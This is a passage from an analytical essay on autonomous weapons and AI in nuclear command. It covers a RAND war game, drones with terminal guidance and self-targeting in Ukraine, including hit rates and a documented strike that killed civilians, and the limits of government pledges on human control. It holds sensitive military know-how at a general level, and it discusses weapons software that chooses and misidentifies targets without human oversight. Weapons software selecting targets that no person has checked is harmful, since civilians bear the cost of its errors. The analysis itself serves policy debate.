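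The model's assumption that speed favours the attacker may be wrong. Fast interceptors favour the defender, and an attacker that doubts its new software may expect less from a surprise attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz himself points out that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, often under severe time pressure, so losing faster would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He adds that this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

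At the NTI event, he saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces. That ranking is plausible because governments are less cautious with drones and patrol boats than with nuclear weapons.

### RAND's war game

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tried to observe some of these pressures in a war game. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia where all four had large numbers of autonomous systems. No country had such forces at the time, so the players had to imagine them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, describes the moves.

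China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. RAND reports that players used these settings to signal resolve. China watched the exercises but took no other action.

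On the advice of its AI, China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

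RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation emphasized misunderstanding more than speed in its account. The American side did not know how to interpret the single destroyer, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed ships and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

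The researchers distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is present in the fighting. They thought escalation least likely where people decide and machines fight, because people can pause and losing machines matters less than losing people. They thought it most likely where machines decide and people are at risk. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the first arrangement and the Chinese forces to the second. The drawback of the more cautious arrangement was that it let China choose when to escalate. A government that considered only the military lesson of this result might delegate more decisions to machines.

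One game can prove very little. Even if only 5 per cent of such games escalated, this could have been one of them. The game also opened with a Chinese declaration that made conflict likely. There was no matching game without autonomous systems, so the same players might have fired missiles at each other with ordinary ships too. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

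The game is still useful for finding possibilities that planners had missed, such as a blockade that its target could not interpret. To measure how much autonomy adds to the risk, researchers would need many games with randomly assigned conditions. CSIS, another Washington think tank, ran crisis games this way in 2023 and reported them in *Algorithmic Stability*.

### Uncrewed losses and restraint

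Some of the same evidence suggests that using uncrewed machines can also encourage restraint, because a leader who loses one faces less public anger and can more easily decide not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that the deaths they would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. American officials told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump would have found it much harder to cancel the strikes if the aircraft had carried a crew.

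But if countries forgive uncrewed losses more easily, their enemies are also more tempted to inflict them. Iran might have hesitated to shoot at a crewed plane. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft first, and the United States and Japan tolerated this for a while before sinking the submarine. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better because an attacker knows that killing their crews risks retaliation. Uncrewed forces could therefore lead to more small attacks, each less likely to lead to a large one. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on how many attacks there are and how often one leads to deaths.

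The argument for restraint also depends on a person deciding how to respond. Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019. Boats programmed to fire two missiles for every boat lost would respond the same way whether or not the lost boat had a crew, unless someone had programmed them to treat the two cases differently. A navy could sharply reduce the risk of a chain reaction by requiring an officer to approve any response to the loss of an uncrewed boat. But an enemy could destroy more boats while the officer decided, and a navy already short of boats might be unwilling to accept that risk.

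## Since 2022: drones that finish the attack by themselves in Ukraine

An officer can approve an attack by an uncrewed weapon only while the radio link to it works. In Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, both armies constantly jam these links. The most common weapon they are trying to stop is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and a jammer close to the target drowns out the pilot's distant transmitter. Both sides have turned to software that steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot.

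### How terminal guidance works

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules about the size of a bar of soap. Each module contains a chip, software and sometimes a camera, and fits many kinds of drone.

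With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the target area and marks an object on the screen. The software stores the object's appearance, looks for the best match in each new frame of video and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone carries on until it hits something.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A Russian drone team was sheltering in abandoned warehouses, and jamming had brought down two ordinary drones sent to attack it. A third crew used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map. The pilot then locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall, while another drone filmed the attack. The crew did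 not learn whether they had hurt anyone.

Under the US directive, a drone used this way is semi-autonomous, like many guided missiles, because a person chose the target. But circumstances can change before the drone arrives. At 100 km/h it covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72, and in that time a bus could pull up beside the marked truck. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as keeping a human in the loop because operators can override the software, but a pilot whose link has been jammed can't call off the attack.

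### From marked targets to chosen ones

In the next step, the software proposes the target by scanning the video and drawing a box around anything that resembles a tank or a truck. The pilot then accepts or ignores it. According to CSIS, the software in one Ukrainian module, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and several kinds of military vehicle. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that such recognition was routine in Ukraine by mid-2026. A tired pilot may accept whatever the software has boxed, a problem known as automation bias.

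If the software also picks the target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, and this can be a small change. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for the target by itself. The operator chooses the area and the type of object, and the software chooses which object to hit.

The evidence that Russia has taken this step is fairly good. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian drones that reportedly find, classify and select targets without an operator's approval. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, with coloured wings to help them recognize each other. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three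 Ukrainians*, Ukrainian military intelligence has separately described another Russian drone, the V2U, which navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain and chooses its own targets.

CSIS says that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are easier to reconcile if end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives only a goal and works out its own route and method of attack, because a weapon can fall well short of that and still select its own target.

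The evidence for Ukraine is weaker. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports the Khartiia brigade's statement that the Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot, but that doesn't establish that anyone has used it to attack a target no person had chosen. A Ukrainian startup and Fedorov have promoted "mother drones" that carry two attack drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets autonomously, but Stepanenko considered it unclear how autonomous they really were.

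| What the software does | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an attack on a marked target | Regular combat use | Combat use since 2023, with early faults |
| Proposes a target to the pilot | Regular combat use | Less well documented |
| Picks the target | Tests, according to Fedorov | Combat trials, according to Ukrainian investigators |

### Hit rates, range and cost

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's interviews. Terminal guidance and related navigation software reportedly raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. The interviewees included companies that sell the software. Landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target also often counted as a hit, even if the drone missed a particular point on it.

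A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told a journalist in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". He said that it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognize a target at 500 metres, as Stepanenko reports. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that AI drones still could not hit moving trucks. The company behind ZIR, however, claimed hits on targets moving at up to 64 km/h. That figure may come from favourable conditions, or the company's product may be better than most.

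The number of drones with guidance is also uncertain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who conducted the study, estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). No reliable count shows whether it achieved this. A Pentagon official expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, so even a million guided drones would be a minority.

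| Measure | Figure | Who measured or claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate without guidance | 10–20% | Interviewees of CSIS |
| Hit rate with guidance | 70–80% | Interviewees of CSIS |
| Range at which software locks on | 1 km on average, 2 km in the best conditions | Interviewees of CSIS |
| Range at which FPV cameras fail to recognize targets | 500 m | Manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko |
| AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000 of about 2 million made | CSIS |
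| Share of Ukraine's 2025 purchases intended to have guidance | At least half | Bondar, in Breaking Defense |

There is no good public average for the price of a guided drone. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots that investigators have found in several Russian drones, costs a few hundred dollars, roughly the price of a simple FPV drone. The extra expense is easy to justify if guidance raises the hit rate from roughly 15 to 75 per cent, because an army then needs 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7. At those rates, a guided drone could cost up to five times as much as an ordinary one before it became the more expensive way to hit a target.

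### Testing at the front

Ukrainian companies do much of their drone testing in combat. Units report what went wrong, and the companies change the software. The companies use small recognition models that they can retrain quickly. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then updates every sensor remotely.

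Formal approval is fast too. In the first nine months of 2024 Ukraine approved 140 designs of uncrewed aircraft and 33 of ground robots, or roughly two every three days. Officials also "codify" guidance modules as separate components in line with NATO standards. This makes the modules easier to buy in bulk, but buyers learn little from it about how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. According to CSIS, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025, so it would have been hard to single out such weapons for stricter review, as the US directive does.

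Trials at the front are still tests, and in some respects better ones than peacetime trials, because they take place in real jamming and smoke, against an enemy who adapts. A Ukrainian defence ministry team also measures false identifications by recognition software, using a separate set of test images that includes tanks under nets and in bushes. Testing in these ways can reveal in days a fault that might never appear on a test range.

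But a hit rate doesn't show where the other drones went. A pilot who has lost the video can't see what the drone struck unless another aircraft is watching, much as a U-boat crew at depth could hear a torpedo explode without knowing what it had hit. The comparison between guided and unguided drones is also not controlled. Units may save guided drones for targets they have already located well, or give them to their best pilots, and either would make guidance look more effective than it is.

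By spring 2025 the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to its maker. Even if 1,000 recorded attacks included no strike on the wrong target, that record would not rule out up to about 3,000 wrong strikes by a fleet of a million drones. Quick updates make testing in combat attractive, but the count would have to restart after each one.

### Failures on record

Russia's Lancet-3, a larger attack drone, provided an early public example. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Nobody seems to have been harmed. The footage shows that a drone can turn away from the target a person has marked, but not how often this happens.

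The most serious documented case occurred on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. A Russian Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, exploded beside a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software had chosen the final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building.

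The investigators found no antenna for a pilot's signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone proves little, because the drone could have followed a preset route. The onboard computer is better evidence. The experts said its unencrypted contents included images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone would recognize and attack.

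The evidence has gaps. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), reporters saw the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. All the investigators came from one side in the war. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings were confirmed.

Even if the findings are right, this is a poor example of software choosing the wrong target. People sent the drone to attack a petrol station, and they are responsible for that choice. The drone's failure was in steering round a building. If it had worked as intended, it would have hit propane tanks at the station, so a better-tested drone might have killed more people.

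There seems to be no well-documented case of a self-targeting drone hitting its own side's troops in this war, although the expert quoted by UNN warns that a navigation error on a long flight could endanger them. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because armies rarely publicize such accidents and the explosion often destroys the evidence. At 30 to 50 launches a day, Russia would have flown 900 to 1,500 self-targeting drones in one month of 2025, yet the first documented deaths came more than a year later. It is more likely that nobody could tell these drones' victims from those of piloted drones than that the drones harmed nobody. Ukrainian companies also encrypt their software, so Russian investigators might not be able to prove from wreckage that a Ukrainian drone had chosen its own target.

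For terminal guidance on a marked target, the low number of reported accidents is more believable. Crews often use it against vehicles and positions close to the front, where few civilians remain. Guidance may also prevent accidents. At the hit rates CSIS reports, piloted drones miss nearly six times for every hit, while guided ones miss once for every three hits. Each miss brings an armed drone down somewhere its pilot did not intend. On this view, the software only carries out a human decision more accurately than a pilot with a frozen screen could. This argument is persuasive where the lock is short and the target is clearly military. It is weaker as the range grows, or if the software can lose the marked object and then lock onto something similar.

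### Defeat, manpower or jamming

Jamming is the simplest explanation for terminal guidance. Stepanenko describes the Ukrainian work on it as a response to Russian jamming and to drones that lost their signal before reaching their targets. Both armies also adopted another solution that needs no AI, a drone that receives its commands through a long optical fibre it unwinds as it flies. In 2024 and early 2025 they put more effort into expanding their use of fibre-optic drones because guidance software was not yet good enough. An army willing to field any system, however bad, would have had less reason to do this.

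Ukraine wants to automate more of the fighting because it has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS calls replacing Ukrainians in direct combat an "existential necessity". A typical FPV strike still takes three to six people. Soldiers can learn to use a guided drone in 30 minutes to a day, but they need much longer to learn to fly an ordinary one well. If one person could eventually direct many drones, a smaller army could hold more ground.

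Fear of defeat shows most clearly in what Ukrainian leaders say about the next step. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, former defence minister Fedorov argues that Ukraine must first survive, and should build autonomous weapons before Russia does and regulate them afterwards. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* reports that some Ukrainian commanders resisted his plans while he was minister, and thought a rapid move to uncrewed warfare was out of touch with conditions in the trenches.

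Russia does not fit the argument about defeat well. It was on the offensive for most of this period, yet it appears to have gone further than Ukraine with drones that pick their own targets. CSIS attributes this to Russia lacking the ethical and regulatory limits that constrain Western countries. Russia also had a practical reason, because Ukraine was jamming satellite navigation.

A guided FPV drone is also not a gamble for resurrection, because if it fails, its user usually loses only a few hundred dollars and misses a target. An army confident of victory would field it too. The war therefore supports the narrower claim that fighting makes both sides move weapons from prototype to combat faster. It would support the claim about defeat more strongly if Ukraine, under growing pressure, stopped having humans choose targets while its own tests still showed serious errors.

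### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces with small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. In the operation, which it called Spiderweb, Ukraine launched the drones close to several air bases and struck parked aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told reporters that the number was closer to 20, with about 10 destroyed.

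Pilots flew the drones, with autonomy as a backup. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on a planned route and their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. Ukraine has not shown how many drones completed attacks this way, and no independent investigator has confirmed the account. If it is accurate, people chose the bases and the kinds of aircraft, but the software may sometimes have chosen which individual aircraft to hit. Whether that counts as selection under the US definition depends on how precisely the planners had specified the targets.

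Russia's published nuclear policy allows for nuclear use after an attack on sites whose loss would undermine its nuclear retaliation, but Russia answered this attack with conventional missiles and drones. This was probably partly because Ukraine claimed responsibility at once, so nobody in Moscow had to guess whether a machine had malfunctioned. The attack also left untouched Russia's land-based missiles and missile submarines, which provide most of its second-strike capability, and that probably helped too.

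This is some evidence against the fear that any strike on nuclear forces leads quickly to nuclear war, though one case is weak evidence. Any danger came from the decision to attack bombers, which people made after long planning, and piloted drones without AI could have created the same danger. Autonomy matters more for which targets such an attack could reach. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is harder to stop by jamming, even at a base thousands of kilometres from the front. Parked bombers are easy targets because they are large and stand in the open. Mobile missile launchers, which matter far more to Russia's ability to retaliate, are harder targets because they can move and hide, and Ukraine's guidance software in 2025 still had trouble following a truck.

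## 2022–2026: AI in nuclear command and the promises of human control

An enemy that could track Russia's mobile launchers would threaten its ability to retaliate far more than the raid on its bombers did. AI might one day help an enemy track them, even if Russia kept AI out of its own nuclear command. Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly address a different danger, that of a machine deciding to launch.

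In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a caricature and says nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide. This is a slight overstatement, because under the American proposal of 2019, software would have chosen among responses that the president had approved in advance. But no government has publicly taken up that proposal, and AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through other tasks.

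### AI along the command chain

The Pentagon is putting most of its AI effort into non-nuclear uses. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for command systems. Daryl Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote more alarmingly in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that American, Chinese and Russian forces were racing to put AI into both nuclear command and conventional systems. He names no nuclear system that contains AI, so Scharre and Depp are the better guide to the United States.

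Governments publish little about AI in nuclear command, so it helps to distinguish official statements from press and technical reports, and both from inference. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) does this for those three countries. The evidence on Russia is thinner.

Official American plans for using AI to detect and assess an attack are vague. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and that he saw openings for it in the "nuclear systems architecture". Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, sees this as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3. China's official white paper of November 2025 lists early warning among the capabilities it is building, and Saalman infers that AI would help to sort the data. According to more specific press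 reports, researchers at a Chinese air force academy have worked on software that predicts the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. India's official papers link military AI to borders, terrorism and conventional war, and a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Little public evidence shows whether Russia uses machine learning in early warning.

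All four governments officially reserve the decision on nuclear use for people, though their wording differs. They are less clear about what software may advise those people. Chinese military researchers have reportedly connected an experimental AI system to commercial language models so that it could learn more about human opponents, and a Chinese company supplies the armed forces with an AI war-gaming program. Neither is publicly known to have a role in nuclear planning.

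Saalman reports that the US Air Force's nuclear weapons centre lists radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's voice-conference system as candidates for AI in transmitting orders. In 2020 a branch of the Chinese armed forces reportedly bought an AI platform that detects cyberattacks, though it may not protect nuclear networks. Russia's Perimeter system partly automated the sending of orders decades ago without AI. There is nothing comparable in public Indian sources.

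The countries differ most at the last link, execution. In 2016 the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he expected the new B-21 to carry a crew because he liked having a man in the loop, and the United States did not pursue an uncrewed nuclear version. Russia has officially pursued uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. China's use of AI at this link is mostly inferred. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and AI image recognition would help it hit moving ships. An Indian laboratory director said in 2025 that AI was streamlining the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni, but this does not affect who launches them.

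The least controversial uses of AI are in designing and maintaining nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy has an official strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and monitor warheads, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models. Errors in this work could be serious, but engineers usually have time to find them.

### How a false picture could reach a leader

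AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the general who had expressed doubts about nuclear uses of AI in 2019, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. But he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Cotton's testimony is consistent with the first judgement only if "directly" excludes software that advises people. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems. Many conventional sensors and networks feed into these systems or could do so.

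Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers leaving their base. A language model includes the sighting in a daily summary, and an analyst uses the summary to write an assessment. A second program raises its estimate of the enemy's readiness because two documents now report the sighting. The president hears that several sources agree, but they are all based on one misread photograph, and nobody in the room knows that AI was involved.

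Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An adviser who knew AI had been used could question the assessment, but would still need time to check the answers. An enemy could also deliberately mislead officials, for example with a fake recording of a leader's order.

Human review may not catch such errors if reviewers work fast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, cites a press report that an operator of Project Maven, an American program that identifies targets, can approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30. That leaves 45 seconds for each. Ford adds that he cannot judge from outside whether such operators have stopped thinking or have become better at their job.

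Intelligence agencies made grave errors long before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may be much the same. The larger change is probably that one error can spread to more documents before anyone checks it.

The software's assessment also depends heavily on which data it receives. Lin argues that an AI combining all warning data would almost certainly have treated the simulated attack of November 1979 as real, but that an AI with direct access to satellite and radar data might not have.

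### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

A second strike depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find. AI could help find them by combining satellite images, drone video and underwater sensor data faster than analysts can. Even imperfect AI could cause trouble. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarizes, argued that AI need not destroy a country's ability to retaliate, because making that ability less credible is enough. According to the report, American work on tracking mobile launchers had already made China and Russia more concerned. A threatened country could blind the enemy's sensors or deceive its algorithms, but it might still have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

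Americans have similar worries about their own forces. In 2024 a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested exploring a road-mobile missile, partly because AI and better sensors might one day expose American submarines.

A calculation shows why fear can grow quickly. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

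| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The country's leaders do not know which row of the table describes their situation. If they come to suspect that better tracking has moved them from the first row to the third, their estimated risk of losing all their nuclear missiles rises from less than one in 1,000 to more than one in three. Even in the third row, an attacker has a 64 per cent chance of facing at least one surviving nuclear missile, which should deter almost anyone. Better tracking could therefore badly frighten the defender without tempting a sensible attacker, and the danger is that the frightened defender acts first.

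If the attacker also has to destroy one hidden submarine, and has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the risk in the third row falls from 36 per cent to under 4 per cent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz doubts that AI will make the oceans or the roads transparent. He points out that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 10 kilometres in 15 minutes, and the attacker would have to hit all the launchers at once. Under water, small drones have little power and can hardly communicate, and even a narrow passage would need a very large number of sensors. These are good reasons to think that a disarming attack will remain reckless, but they are less reassuring to a government that cannot see what its enemy's sensors have found.

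### Attacks on shared command systems

In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, an attack on the enemy's command posts, radars or satellites may also damage its nuclear command. Ford thinks AI adds more nuclear risk in conventional war than inside nuclear command. Leaders in such a war have to win battles while keeping the enemy from using nuclear weapons, and he argues that planners could train AI much more easily for the first task than for the second. Software designed to find the quickest way to paralyse an army would recommend attacking its command posts. If some of those posts also control nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

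Lin describes a version set in space, where an AI has authority to use non-nuclear weapons against the satellites that guide the enemy's conventional weapons. The enemy could well see their loss as a strategic threat, especially if the same satellites also serve its nuclear forces. No AI is part of any country's nuclear command in this scenario. The threat to satellites is real. Hays notes that China is deploying weapons that endanger the ones American NC3 depends on.

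Human planners could choose the same targets, and have done so in the past. AI mainly increases the number of targets and the speed at which they are chosen. An officer approving 80 targets an hour would get through a list of 1,000 in about 12 hours, and would have 45 seconds per target to notice, for example, that a radar is also used to detect missiles. An armed force could programme its software never to propose known nuclear sites, and Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" of roughly this kind. They would work only for sites whose nuclear role the attacker knows, and governments usually keep that role secret.

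The little evidence from real wars is moderately reassuring. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and neither did Russia after the attack on its bombers. But the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted only a few days, and neither side was close to losing.

### States that doubt their second strike

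In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that states less sure of their second-strike capability will take greater risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Automation can offer speed and endurance, but with some loss of reliability. A government that could lose its whole arsenal in an hour may accept that tradeoff, while one whose submarines would survive any attack has no reason to. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States.

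Autocrats may have an additional reason to automate nuclear command, because they often distrust their own officers. Automation reduces the number of people who could refuse an order to launch.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. As the argument predicts, American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automation, and Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Yet Russia has a large force of missile submarines and should be fairly confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz instead attributes Russia's interest to its conventional forces being weaker than those of the United States. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

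Conventional inferiority matters most to a state that is losing. Some months into a war that is going badly, a nuclear-armed country might have lost radars and communications to enemy bombing meant to win the air battle, while enemy drones hunted for anything that looked like a missile launcher. Some of its trained warning crews might be dead. Even if nobody had deliberately attacked its nuclear forces, confidence in them could fall, and its leaders could fear that a strike on the capital might kill them before they gave an order. Automated assessment would then seem to replace the lost crews, and automatic retaliation would seem to ensure a response if the leaders were killed. A ruler who expects to die after any defeat may also give too little weight to the risk of a mistaken launch.

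There are several reasons to think such a country would still hold back. It could hardly build new nuclear command software in the middle of a war, so its leaders could only switch on what engineers had already installed. They could instead authorize local commanders to launch, which requires no AI and might be just as dangerous. And a ruler who threatens nuclear use to stop an enemy's advance needs to control whether and when he carries out the threat. An automatic system would make the threat more frightening but take that control away.

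This last point is close to one of Horowitz's reasons for doubting the alarm, which is that leaders want to keep their freedom to act. His main reason is that armed forces want systems that work. He also argues that some of the feared technologies could reassure a weak state with few weapons, which might feel safer if uncrewed aircraft or submarines could keep some of those weapons away from their bases for months. He expects most states to avoid such systems, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

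He thinks the danger will also change over time. Once early enthusiasm turns to distrust, officers may ignore a program that could have identified a false alarm. For missile warning, though, he suggests that slightly too much distrust could usefully protect against automation bias. A country at war would have less opportunity to develop that distrust, because its crews would be learning the system while depending on it.

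### What the promises cover

In a working paper for the August 2022 review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The promise therefore covers the assessment of an attack, which informs the decision, as well as the work of the crews who execute it. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. That may make the promise stronger, since it applies to automation of any kind.

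In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That affirmation covers only the decision itself, so a leader could abide by it while machines did all the work before and after.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. It protects the steps that follow a decision but does not mention the information the president uses to make it.

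The national reports to the 2026 treaty conference added little. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it had promised this for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The two versions may mean the same thing, but under the newer wording a government could claim that one person somewhere in the process is enough. France cited its 2022 promise. According to an unofficial translation, Russia reported that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", but it didn't name any step in the chain.

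| What software might do | US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Section 1638 | Russian report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Against policy | Probably forbidden |
| Assess a warning unchecked, after which a leader decides | Forbidden if the assessment is "critical" | Allowed | Not covered | Unclear |
| Carry out a leader's order without a crew | Forbidden | Allowed | Against policy | Unclear |
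| Attack a warning satellite with a conventional weapon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

*A plain reading of the wording. Governments may interpret it differently.*

Other pledges are no more exact. In June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In its white paper of November 2025, China called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without specifying nuclear ones. This does not withdraw Xi's affirmation of a year earlier, but Saalman sees it as a sign that China's position could change. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the countries most tempted by automation.

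### Definitions, verification and talks

None of these texts mentions sensors or warning data, sets a minimum time for a person to think, or defines human control. Lin describes a command chain in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, which a leader then accepts or rejects. Technically there is a human in the loop, but all of the leader's information comes from the software. Critics of such a chain can use the word "informing" in the 2022 paper to make a stronger argument than Lin allows, though a government could still answer that an officer is watching the screen.

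Governments have not agreed on better wording either. In comments prompted by a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Pakistan used the phrase with approval. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association.

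Even an agreed text would be hard to enforce. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Lin adds that inspectors inside a command centre would have to examine the code as it runs, and that a government could easily disguise what a program is for. He concludes that states cannot verify limits on military AI and should not rely on them.

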